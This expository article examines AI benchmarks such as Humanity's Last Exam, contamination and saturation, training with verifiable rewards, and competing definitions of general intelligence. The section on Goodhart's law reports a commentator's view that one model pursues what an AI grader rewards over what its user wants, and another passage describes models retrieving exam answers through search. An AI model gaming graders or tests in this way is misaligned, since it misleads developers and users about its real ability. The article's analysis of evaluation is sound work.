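# The search for a single benchmark of general intelligence, and how training against benchmarks undermines them

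## Benchmarks, training and the problem in outline

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a passage from enormous amounts of text and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release models, and buyers, forecasters and policymakers treat the scores as a record of progress. Each benchmark tests only some of what a model can do, and many people in the field would like one that measures a model's general capability with a single number. But a developer can train a model to do well on almost any test that a computer can mark, and the score may then rise by more than the ability it is meant to measure.

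### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark needs tasks and a verifier, which is the program, answer key, rubric or judge that decides whether an attempt is correct. A task might ask how many positive divisors the number 360 has. The answer is 24, but even for a question this simple, designing the verifier involves choices. A program that checks for the characters "24" at the end of a reply will reject "twenty-four" and accept a lucky guess. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) handled equivalent answers by having a second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compare each reply with the key.

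A programming task often has no answer key, because many different solutions would work. Suppose a model is given a folder of source code and told to repair a function that miscounts the days between two dates whenever 29 February falls between them. The verifier runs a suite of small tests, each of which calls the function with chosen dates and compares the result with the right one. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal, uses pass-or-fail test suites like this, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 coding tasks, adds a rubric that a language model applies, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero.

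Both examples are verifiable tasks, meaning that a verifier can score the result automatically. An essay on whether to reform the calendar would be hard or impossible to score this way.

A language model by itself only produces text. To open files and run commands, it needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions during a test. The harness can change a score considerably. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% on a set of exam questions by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, code execution and a few other aids. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of the company's results, includes both figures.

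The public sees a reported score, usually the share of tasks that a model gets right on a single attempt. This score depends on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when the rule required success every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same task.

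Refusals raise a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the questions on one exam. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, the model ranked at or near the top when testers let an older Claude model answer in its place, but markedly lower when they counted refusals as failures. The article gives the model's 53% as the highest score yet recorded on that exam, although Anthropic had already reported 56.8% for Mythos Preview. Scores from different testers are often inconsistent in this way.

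### Held-out tests, contamination and saturation

A model whose training data states that 360 has 24 divisors can answer the question above without being able to count the divisors of 700. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A model with a search tool can also find the answer during the test. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it therefore blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another Claude model check the transcripts for signs of retrieved answers, and re-marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

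The usual defence is a held-out test, made up of tasks that model developers do not train on, so that the score shows how well a model handles unseen problems. The makers of a public benchmark can also keep a private set and compare results on the two. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably learned those questions rather than the subject. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* gives contamination and "benchmark hacking" as the reasons for keeping a private set. Testers now rely heavily on secrecy. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its composite index so that private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the weight, the first time they have been the majority.

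Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test covering many academic subjects. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because of saturation. Near the maximum, a difference of a point or two may be due as much to mistakes in the answer key as to differences between the models.

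### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through a very large collection of documents and repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words or fragments slightly more likely. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, and it may well follow one exam question with another.

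Developers then tune the model to imitate sample replies. They also tune it using human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and say which is better, and training makes the model more likely to give replies like the preferred ones.

The more recent addition is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If five of sixteen attempts at the divisor question end in 24, training strengthens the patterns of working that led to those five, and nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of the training process. He observed that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans,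 such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations and revisiting earlier steps.

RLVR needs tasks and a verifier, and a benchmark of verifiable tasks provides both. The broken date function and its test suite would work equally well for testing a model or training one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how quickly a hard benchmark can age. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, they built it because leading models were quickly reaching near-perfect scores on existing tests. It has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors who competed for a prize pool of $500,000. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is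 which syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms are closed, according to recent research on the text's medieval pronunciation.

The organisers tried every submission on leading models before any human reviewer saw it, and rejected questions the models could answer. They logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed, and expert reviewers cut these down to the final set. The low scores at launch therefore partly resulted from this selection, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. Any later model will score somewhat higher on questions chosen because the models of 2024 failed them, even if it is no more capable and just fails on different questions.

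The best result in the paper was 13.4%, by o3-mini at its high setting, on the text-only questions that make up about 87% of the exam. Among models that could also take the questions with images, OpenAI's o1 led with 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which turned out to be slightly too early. The peer-reviewed account appeared in *Nature* on 29 January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. Two weeks later the record was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to the same article. Mythos Preview passed 50% in April 2026.

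Errors in the answer key accounted for part of the remaining gap. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. In September 2026 they issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with it on 27 October, 21 months after the original's release. Claude Opus 5.5 then led with 68%, scoring 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. Within a month Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.2%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to it. Scores on the refined set are not comparable with the older ones, but it has less room for improvement than the original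 had at its launch.

Models became more capable over those months, which surely explains a large part of the rise in scores. But the questions were also public the whole time, and many of them suit RLVR. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, counts 976 mathematics problems among 2,158 text-only questions. Outsiders can't tell from a rising score alone whether it comes from general improvement, practice on similar problems or leaked answers.

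### The argument in five premises

The case against a lasting benchmark of general intelligence runs as follows. People dispute every step of it.

1. *A single measure of general ability would be a valuable guide for developers.* It would let them check whether a change in training had produced a better model or just a better exam candidate. Demand for something like it is easy to find. Artificial Analysis claims that its index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, is a more useful basis for comparing language models than any other metric in existence, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a business news report of November 2026, describes the index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. A sceptic can reply that general ability may not be one quantity at all, or that a company selling a coding tool has little use for it.

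2. *Developers will train, directly or indirectly, on any valued score that a computer can calculate.* Direct training puts the benchmark's tasks, or near copies, into the training set. The indirect route can be quite innocent: a team writes practice tasks in the style of the test, or builds several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best. How common each practice is, and how far secrecy and fear of embarrassment restrain it, is a matter of dispute.

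3. *Such training raises the score faster than it raises general ability.* This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and pursues what an AI grader will reward, yet struggles to work out what its user wanted. That is one person's impression and not a measurement. There is also a serious argument on the other side, since the habits that Karpathy describes, if models really acquire them, ought to help with problems that nobody trained on.

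4. *Tests that resist this must be new, varied and realistic.* Novelty makes rehearsal harder, and variety makes narrow practice less profitable. Realism matters for a different reason: if the tasks are close enough to useful work, a developer who trains for them gets a useful model anyway. The designers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, have relied mainly on novelty and difficulty. Others would say that an ordinary test is good enough so long as it stays secret.

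5. *Such tests are hard to verify.* HLE is cheap to mark because its organisers prohibited open-ended questions and asked for short answers. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week office projects with thousands of source files, requires rubrics and comparisons between pairs of finished outputs, and each of these depends on somebody's or some model's judgement. Optimists expect AI judges to become reliable enough for the purpose.

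The argument concludes that no published single benchmark stays a good measure of general intelligence for long, even if nobody cheats. If the first two premises hold, the benchmarks that matter most attract the most training. The third premise implies that this training makes their scores less informative, and the last two imply that it is expensive to keep replacing tests as this happens.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. If training on a test improved general ability as fast as it improved the score, a benchmark would stay valid however much developers trained on it, and the conclusion would fail. Cheap and reliable verification of realistic work would weaken the argument less. Individual benchmarks might still stop being useful quickly, but developers could replace them so easily that it would hardly matter. If general ability is not a single quantity, the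 search fails even without training against benchmarks.

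## What a measure of general intelligence would measure

"General ability" can mean succeeding at many kinds of task, learning new ones quickly, or having the mental abilities of an educated adult. Researchers have defined each of these exactly. Some systems rank in opposite orders under different definitions, so anyone who designs a benchmark of general intelligence chooses a definition, knowingly or not.

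### Success in every environment

The AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) give the broadest definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, they surveyed what psychologists and computer scientists had meant by intelligence and condensed it into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their setting, an agent (a program, an animal or a person) exchanges signals with an environment. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and do better.

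The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbol π stands for the agent and Υ(π) for its score. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with an element of chance, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

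Some such weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the strength of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an IQ test question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but people regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for guessing in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. If that criticism is right, the weights are a matter of choice, and different weights can rank the same agents differently.

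Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter candidate, but some candidates run forever, and no general method can distinguish those from slow ones. The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes the description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but that is enough to alter a ranking. If the reference machine had the rules of chess built in as a single instruction, chess would have a very short description and a large weight, and a chess program would score well. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents, though they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the dependence.

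They offer Υ as a definition and only sketch a test. A tester could generate random programs that describe environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. If the tester instead works through the environments in order of length, the tester must reset the agent's memory before each one. Otherwise the agent could learn how the list was put together, which would be a form of training on the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later worked on turning the definition into a usable test and noted that this is not straightforward.

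### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Universal intelligence depends only on what an agent does once the test has begun. Whatever it knew beforehand is free. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made prior knowledge and practice part of the calculation. He defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are what a system already contains before it starts to learn. In simplified form, each task contributes

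value of the task × expected [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

and a system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen scope of tasks. *Skill* is the level of performance that the system has to reach. *Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system holds at the outset. *Experience* is the relevant new information that it takes in during training, on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a good solution that is still missing once you have both the starting system and the simplest program that handles every training example perfectly. When the training examples give away the whole solution, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. The expected value runs over the different courses of training that a system might go through, and a course that leaves it short of the required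 skill counts for nothing.

In a made-up example, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for the first system and 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 for the second. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent on this task, although both now perform equally well.

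The measure divides by experience because a developer can raise a program's skill with more training data without improving its ability to generalise. Chollet's example is a program that stores every situation it has met together with the right action, and in any new situation copies the action from the most similar stored one. It hardly generalises, but with unlimited training data it can master any video game, because eventually every position closely resembles a stored one. A developer can also raise skill with priors, by writing the solution into the program by hand.

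OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play when it beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players below championship level had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks in general closely resembled the copying program. His definition does not depend on that judgement, which was about the systems of the time.

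Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope, because he thinks an absolute scale for all possible minds makes no sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so fitness is general in a way, yet the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus. A test should therefore state which tasks it covers, and he thinks we can currently assess only the range of tasks relevant to humans. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, his formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He presents it as a useful model, not as the one true definition.

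The idea that intelligence is efficient learning has a long history. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Woodrow, who called intelligence the capacity to acquire capacity, and points out that schools more readily consider pupils gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts. Critics mostly object that the definition is too narrow. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet based the ARC-AGI puzzles on his definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a test built around one family of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

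### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and many narrow ones below those. The paper scores ten abilities out of 10 points each and adds up the scores, so that 100% means AGI. It does not try to extract the general factor.

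| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what the tasks require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | everyday facts, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding an unstated rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reordering a short list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
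| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | describing pictures, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | scanning text, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

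The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. Of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, 4 go to induction, 2 each to deduction and to understanding other people's states of mind, and 1 each to planning and to adapting when the rules change without warning. GPT-5 earned all of these except 2 of the 4 points for induction and the point for adapting. In memory retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

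The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they are more useful for showing how the scheme works than for judging what AI can do now. The equal weights reflect a choice to favour breadth, and different weights would give different totals. A single total can also hide the complete absence of an ability, since a system that could not store any new memories could still score 90%.

Legg and Hutter had criticised this general approach 18 years earlier. They argued that human test batteries rely on the assumption that the person taking them isn't a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions. That holds for people and even for apes, but a programmer could build such a bundle, and it might earn a respectable IQ while being next to useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial defence, because their scheme specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set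 of questions. Testers can make up new questions and mark the answers by hand, which makes the scheme harder to train for but also means that two careful testers may arrive at different scores.

### Four hard cases

A chess engine scores poorly under all three definitions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in others. Legg and Hutter rate it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed, then picks the most rewarding action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Under Chollet's formula, Deep Blue scores close to zero even on chess, because its engineers built in the skill and left it nothing to learn. It would also earn very few points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Chollet observes that a human grandmaster, by contrast,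 must have used some general ability to learn chess, because nobody is born knowing it.

A program that stores the right answer to every public question in HLE, and can do nothing else, would get full marks on those questions. It would do badly under all three definitions, as long as Hendrycks and colleagues' testers asked it something new. The philosopher Ned Block proposed a harder case, a table so vast that it holds a sensible reply to anything a human judge could type. Legg and Hutter accept that the table would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, regardless of how it works inside. Under Chollet's definition, it would still score next to nothing, because all of its skill is prior knowledge. Nobody could build the table, but developers can build a model that resembles it a little, with training data so broad that few questions are entirely new to it.

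Definitions of general intelligence disagree about how to rate a model that knows much and learns little. GPT-5 is close to such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 9 out of 10 for knowledge, 0 for storing new memories, and 57% overall. Chollet's formula would penalise such a model for the enormous amount of information that went into it. Universal intelligence would probably also rate it low, because that measure gives most weight to simple abstract environments, where knowledge of chemistry or history doesn't help.

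It is unclear what a benchmark should score. Chollet regards only the system that learns as intelligent, not the finished program it produces. A language model with fixed parameters looks like a finished program, but it can pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples in a prompt, which looks like learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) addresses this by treating what a system has acquired and how efficiently it acquires more as separate quantities. On that view, a deployed system that has stopped learning has zero current efficiency, "not zero intelligence".

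Chollet's formula, by contrast, strongly favours a fast learner that knows nothing. Such a learner should also do well on universal intelligence, losing only the reward it misses while it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would deny it the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, however well it reasoned. A few years of schooling would raise its total sharply, although its capacity to learn might not have changed. Chollet adds that a learner with no assumptions could not be fast, since infinitely many rules fit any set of examples. He credits human speed to inborn expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and space, so the unschooled learner in this example must still have those expectations.

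So the disagreement is mostly about how much credit to give for knowledge. An exam like HLE is reasonable evidence of intelligence if knowledge is part of intelligence, but rather weak evidence if intelligence is how efficiently a system learns.

### Breadth without intelligence, or reasoning alone

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that the dispute over definitions is a reason to give up on the concept of intelligence altogether. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a good system handles many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real inner quality called intelligence explains the results. They keep only the first, which they call generality. They formally define a model's generality as its expected performance over a probability distribution of tasks, and make no claim about what produces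 that performance.

The paper gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. If she assumes that only handball and badminton matter, her robot will fail at polo. If she looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", she may find that the sports make incompatible demands. She does best by aiming at all three sports directly.

They also compare how models rank on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with how they rank on LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of replies. The rankings differ considerably. Puzzle scores do not reliably predict performance on three more practical benchmarks either, which cover answering questions, extracting names from text and coding, so a high puzzle score is a poor guide to usefulness. This is decent evidence against using ARC-AGI as an all-purpose score, but weaker evidence that it fails to measure intelligence.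 Voters may reward a pleasant style or a confident tone, so when the two rankings disagree, either or both could be wrong.

The alternative has its own difficulties. Somebody must choose the distribution of tasks, just as somebody must choose Legg and Hutter's reference machine or Hendrycks and colleagues' weights. Universal intelligence has the same form, since it averages performance over environments, weighted by their simplicity. Dhar and colleagues themselves think that an average is not enough, because two models with equal averages can fail in quite different places. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and calculate how widely a model's successes are scattered along that scale, with low scatter meaning high generality. This score makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the model can do, because the formula gives strange results by itself. If a model that solves every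 task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it improves until it can handle tasks twice as hard, its generality score falls by almost two thirds.

Dhar and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that testing on many tasks gives more reliable estimates. Averaging over 100 independent tasks cuts the error to about a tenth of what a single task would give. But this assumes that the tasks are a fair sample and that the model was not prepared specifically for them. A developer who trains a model on those tasks breaks the second assumption, whether the test is meant to measure intelligence or generality.

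There is also a case for testing only reasoning and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as a compromise. People who otherwise disagree about what intelligence is tend to include both. These abilities are useful in most tasks and necessary in many, including most of those that could make AI transformative or dangerous. Models easily surpass people in knowledge and speed, so leaving these out would also prevent a model from scoring well merely because it had read so much. Under this approach, researchers would first develop the test on people, whose intelligence we can judge more confidently. They would publish how a wide range of people scored, because a single figure for "human performance" does not show whether a model has beaten an average person or an exceptional one.

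A reasoning test predicts other abilities in people because human abilities tend to be correlated, but a model's abilities need not be. By Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, a test of on-the-spot reasoning alone would have scored GPT-4 at 0% and GPT-5 at 70%, compared with 27% and 57% on the full profile of abilities. It would also have completely missed the models' inability to store new memories. A reasoning test therefore seems a fair approximation for some purposes, such as comparing how models handle new problems, but a poor one for deciding whether a model could hold a job.

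### What a pure measure requires

A pure measure of general intelligence is one whose score changes when general ability changes and for no other reason. In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and a pure measure would have perfect construct validity.

A measure of general intelligence has to meet two requirements. Its score must rise when ability improves, which cannot happen if the benchmark is saturated or leaves out the ability that improved. Nothing else should affect the score, including leaked answers, familiarity with the format, refusals and the habits of the judge. The harness is a borderline case. Claude Mythos Preview scores higher on HLE with tools than without them, but this reflects greater ability only if the tools are part of what is being tested, which the tester needs to decide in advance.

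Whether a higher score reflects greater intelligence also depends on how intelligence is defined. Suppose a developer adds a library of medical textbooks to a model's training data. If the model's general knowledge improves, its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme should rise. Under Chollet's definition, the developer has only increased the model's priors, so a score that measured only intelligence should stay the same or fall. Anyone who complains that a company has trained for the test is therefore already assuming some view of what the test is for.

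Under any of the definitions, training a model on the benchmark's own tasks would raise a pure score only as much as it raised the model's general ability. If the model had merely learned those tasks, the score would not change. One could check this in principle.

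## What such a measure would be worth to a developer

Training a leading model costs too much to do several times, so developers try ideas on small models first. They train a few small models, each with a different recipe (a choice of data and settings), then test them and use the winning recipe for the big model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, points out that benchmarks are cheap enough to run throughout this process. But if the wrong recipe scores best on the benchmarks, the developer may not find out until it has paid for the full-size model.

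### Choosing a recipe and buying data

Suppose customers value 100 kinds of task equally, and a developer trains on tests of five of them. The developer can choose between two training recipes.

| | Gain on the five trained kinds | Gain on the other 95 | Average gain over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 10 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recipe B | 4 points | 4 points | 4 |

Recipe A gains 10 points on five tests and nothing on the other 95, an average of 0.5 points. Recipe B gains an average of 4 points, so a pure measure would have favoured it. But A beats B by 6 points on the five tests, so a developer who looks only at those will choose A and get an eighth of the improvement that B offered.

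Running a few of the other 95 tests may not be enough to detect the 4-point gap the developer is looking for. If each test has 100 questions, both models get about half of them right, and their mistakes are independent, chance typically shifts the gap between their scores on one test by about 7 points. Running all 95 tests, or 9,500 questions, reduces the typical error to about 0.7 points.

The example also treats every point as equally valuable. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so a 4-point gain on one test may represent quite a different amount of progress from a 4-point gain on another.

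People who combine benchmarks into a single score have a similar problem with models built like recipe A. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, concentrates on models that nobody has heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, partly because such optimisation would make the estimate of a model's capability unrepresentative.

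Developers also buy practice material for their models, and they need to know how far the gains from it spread. Much of it comes as reinforcement learning environments, which package tasks with a verifier and the software needed to attempt them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, one of the suppliers, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure observed in a leading model. An environment for reconciling invoices is worth much more if it also makes the model more careful with contracts and laboratory records. If it improves only invoice reconciliation, the developer will have to buy another for payroll and another for tax returns. The score on invoices could rise by the same amount in both cases, so the developer can learn very little from it about what to pay for the next environment.

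### Untested work and safeguards

Customers constantly bring tasks that nobody has tested. An insurer might want a model to sort storm-damage claims by how likely they are to end in a dispute, and no benchmark covers that. A pure measure would give the insurer a reasonable first guess at how well the model would do. Existing benchmarks seem to serve such customers poorly. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how useful practitioners find benchmarks, classified 76 of their remarks as describing problems with existing benchmarks and 14 as naming areas that already had enough of them. Such counts depend heavily on what the researchers asked, so this is weak evidence.

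Developers must also decide when a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse. They can test for the dangers they have thought of, but a model may acquire a dangerous skill that nobody trained or tested for. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety and testing document that accompanied its release, Anthropic wrote that it had not optimised the model for cyberattack or defence, and that any such skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities". If that is how dangerous skills usually arise, a jump in general ability should prompt a developer to look for them.

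Anthropic already uses a general score in a similar way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applied an internal version of the Epoch index. The company fitted two straight lines to its models' scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the document, progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the break. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and judged, with less confidence than ever before, that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its own score more uncertain, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a companion summary.

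Anthropic could not have used a single measure of general intelligence to decide which safeguards to apply. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, matched or beat the company's strongest models on many evaluations but was weaker at cyberattacks. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, attributes this weakness partly to Anthropic's avoiding the relevant training. Anthropic reported in a later system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber tests. Two models with similar general scores can therefore need different restrictions. A narrower index is more useful for choosing them, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* builds one from about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

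### Whether developers need it

A developer may not want general ability. If customers pay mostly for programming, it makes sense to train for programming. Suppose the five tests in the example represent a share *w* of what customers value. Recipe A is then worth 10*w* and recipe B is worth 4, so A is better whenever *w* is more than 40%. Many companies might be in that position. Reed himself observes that the industry once set out to find general intelligence and has recently converged on coding and AI research.

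This is a strong objection, but the same problem arises within a single skill. A company that wants a good programming model still needs to know whether a training recipe has improved programming in general or only scores on the programming tests. It also has to guess what customers will want in a year, and a model with broad abilities gives it some protection if it guesses wrong.

Developers already have one fairly general internal measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss in bits is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. Researchers average the loss over text kept out of training. Predicting varied text well takes grammar, facts, some arithmetic and some idea of what people are likely to say, so a lower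 loss usually goes with better performance on many kinds of task. The loss also tends to fall smoothly as models get larger, which lets researchers extrapolate from small models to big ones. It may be the only measure a developer needs for choosing between pretraining recipes.

One weakness of average loss is that it gives every word the same weight. Suppose a solution is 1,000 words long and a single digit determines whether it is correct. A training recipe that raises the probability of the right digit from 1/8 to 1/2 makes the model right four times as often, but it reduces the average loss by only 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002 bits. Another weakness is that the result depends on the text researchers choose. A recipe with more legal documents will look better on legal text.

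The most serious weakness is that loss measures how well a model predicts text, while later training with RLVR rewards it for reaching correct answers. A model's loss on ordinary text can get worse during this stage even as the model becomes more useful. Loss is therefore a poor guide at the stage when benchmark scores are most likely to mislead, because that is when a developer can most easily train on a benchmark of verifiable tasks.

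Private evaluations and user feedback partly fill the gap. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. That is probably broad enough to expose a recipe as lopsided as A. But even private tests become less useful over time. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had retired a set of harder safety questions introduced with Opus 4.6, because recent models scored at or near the maximum. Researchers who keep choosing whichever recipe does best on the private tests are also optimising for those tests, though more slowly than if they trained on them.

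User feedback has an advantage over any test because it comes from real work, but developers get it only after they have chosen a training recipe and trained the model. Users also mostly bring tasks they expect the model to manage, and they may well prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. A pure measure would therefore add least for a company with a narrow product and many customers, and most for one choosing between late-stage training recipes in the hope of broad improvement.

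### Steering research and selling models

A developer could keep the score private for all of these uses. Developers also use scores to win customers, recruit researchers and raise money, which requires publishing them.

The private and public uses conflict. A research team wants to hear bad news early, and would value a pure measure mainly because it would show when months of work had improved only test results. Someone raising money wants a high score, and an inflated score will serve as well as an accurate one, at least until customers notice the difference.

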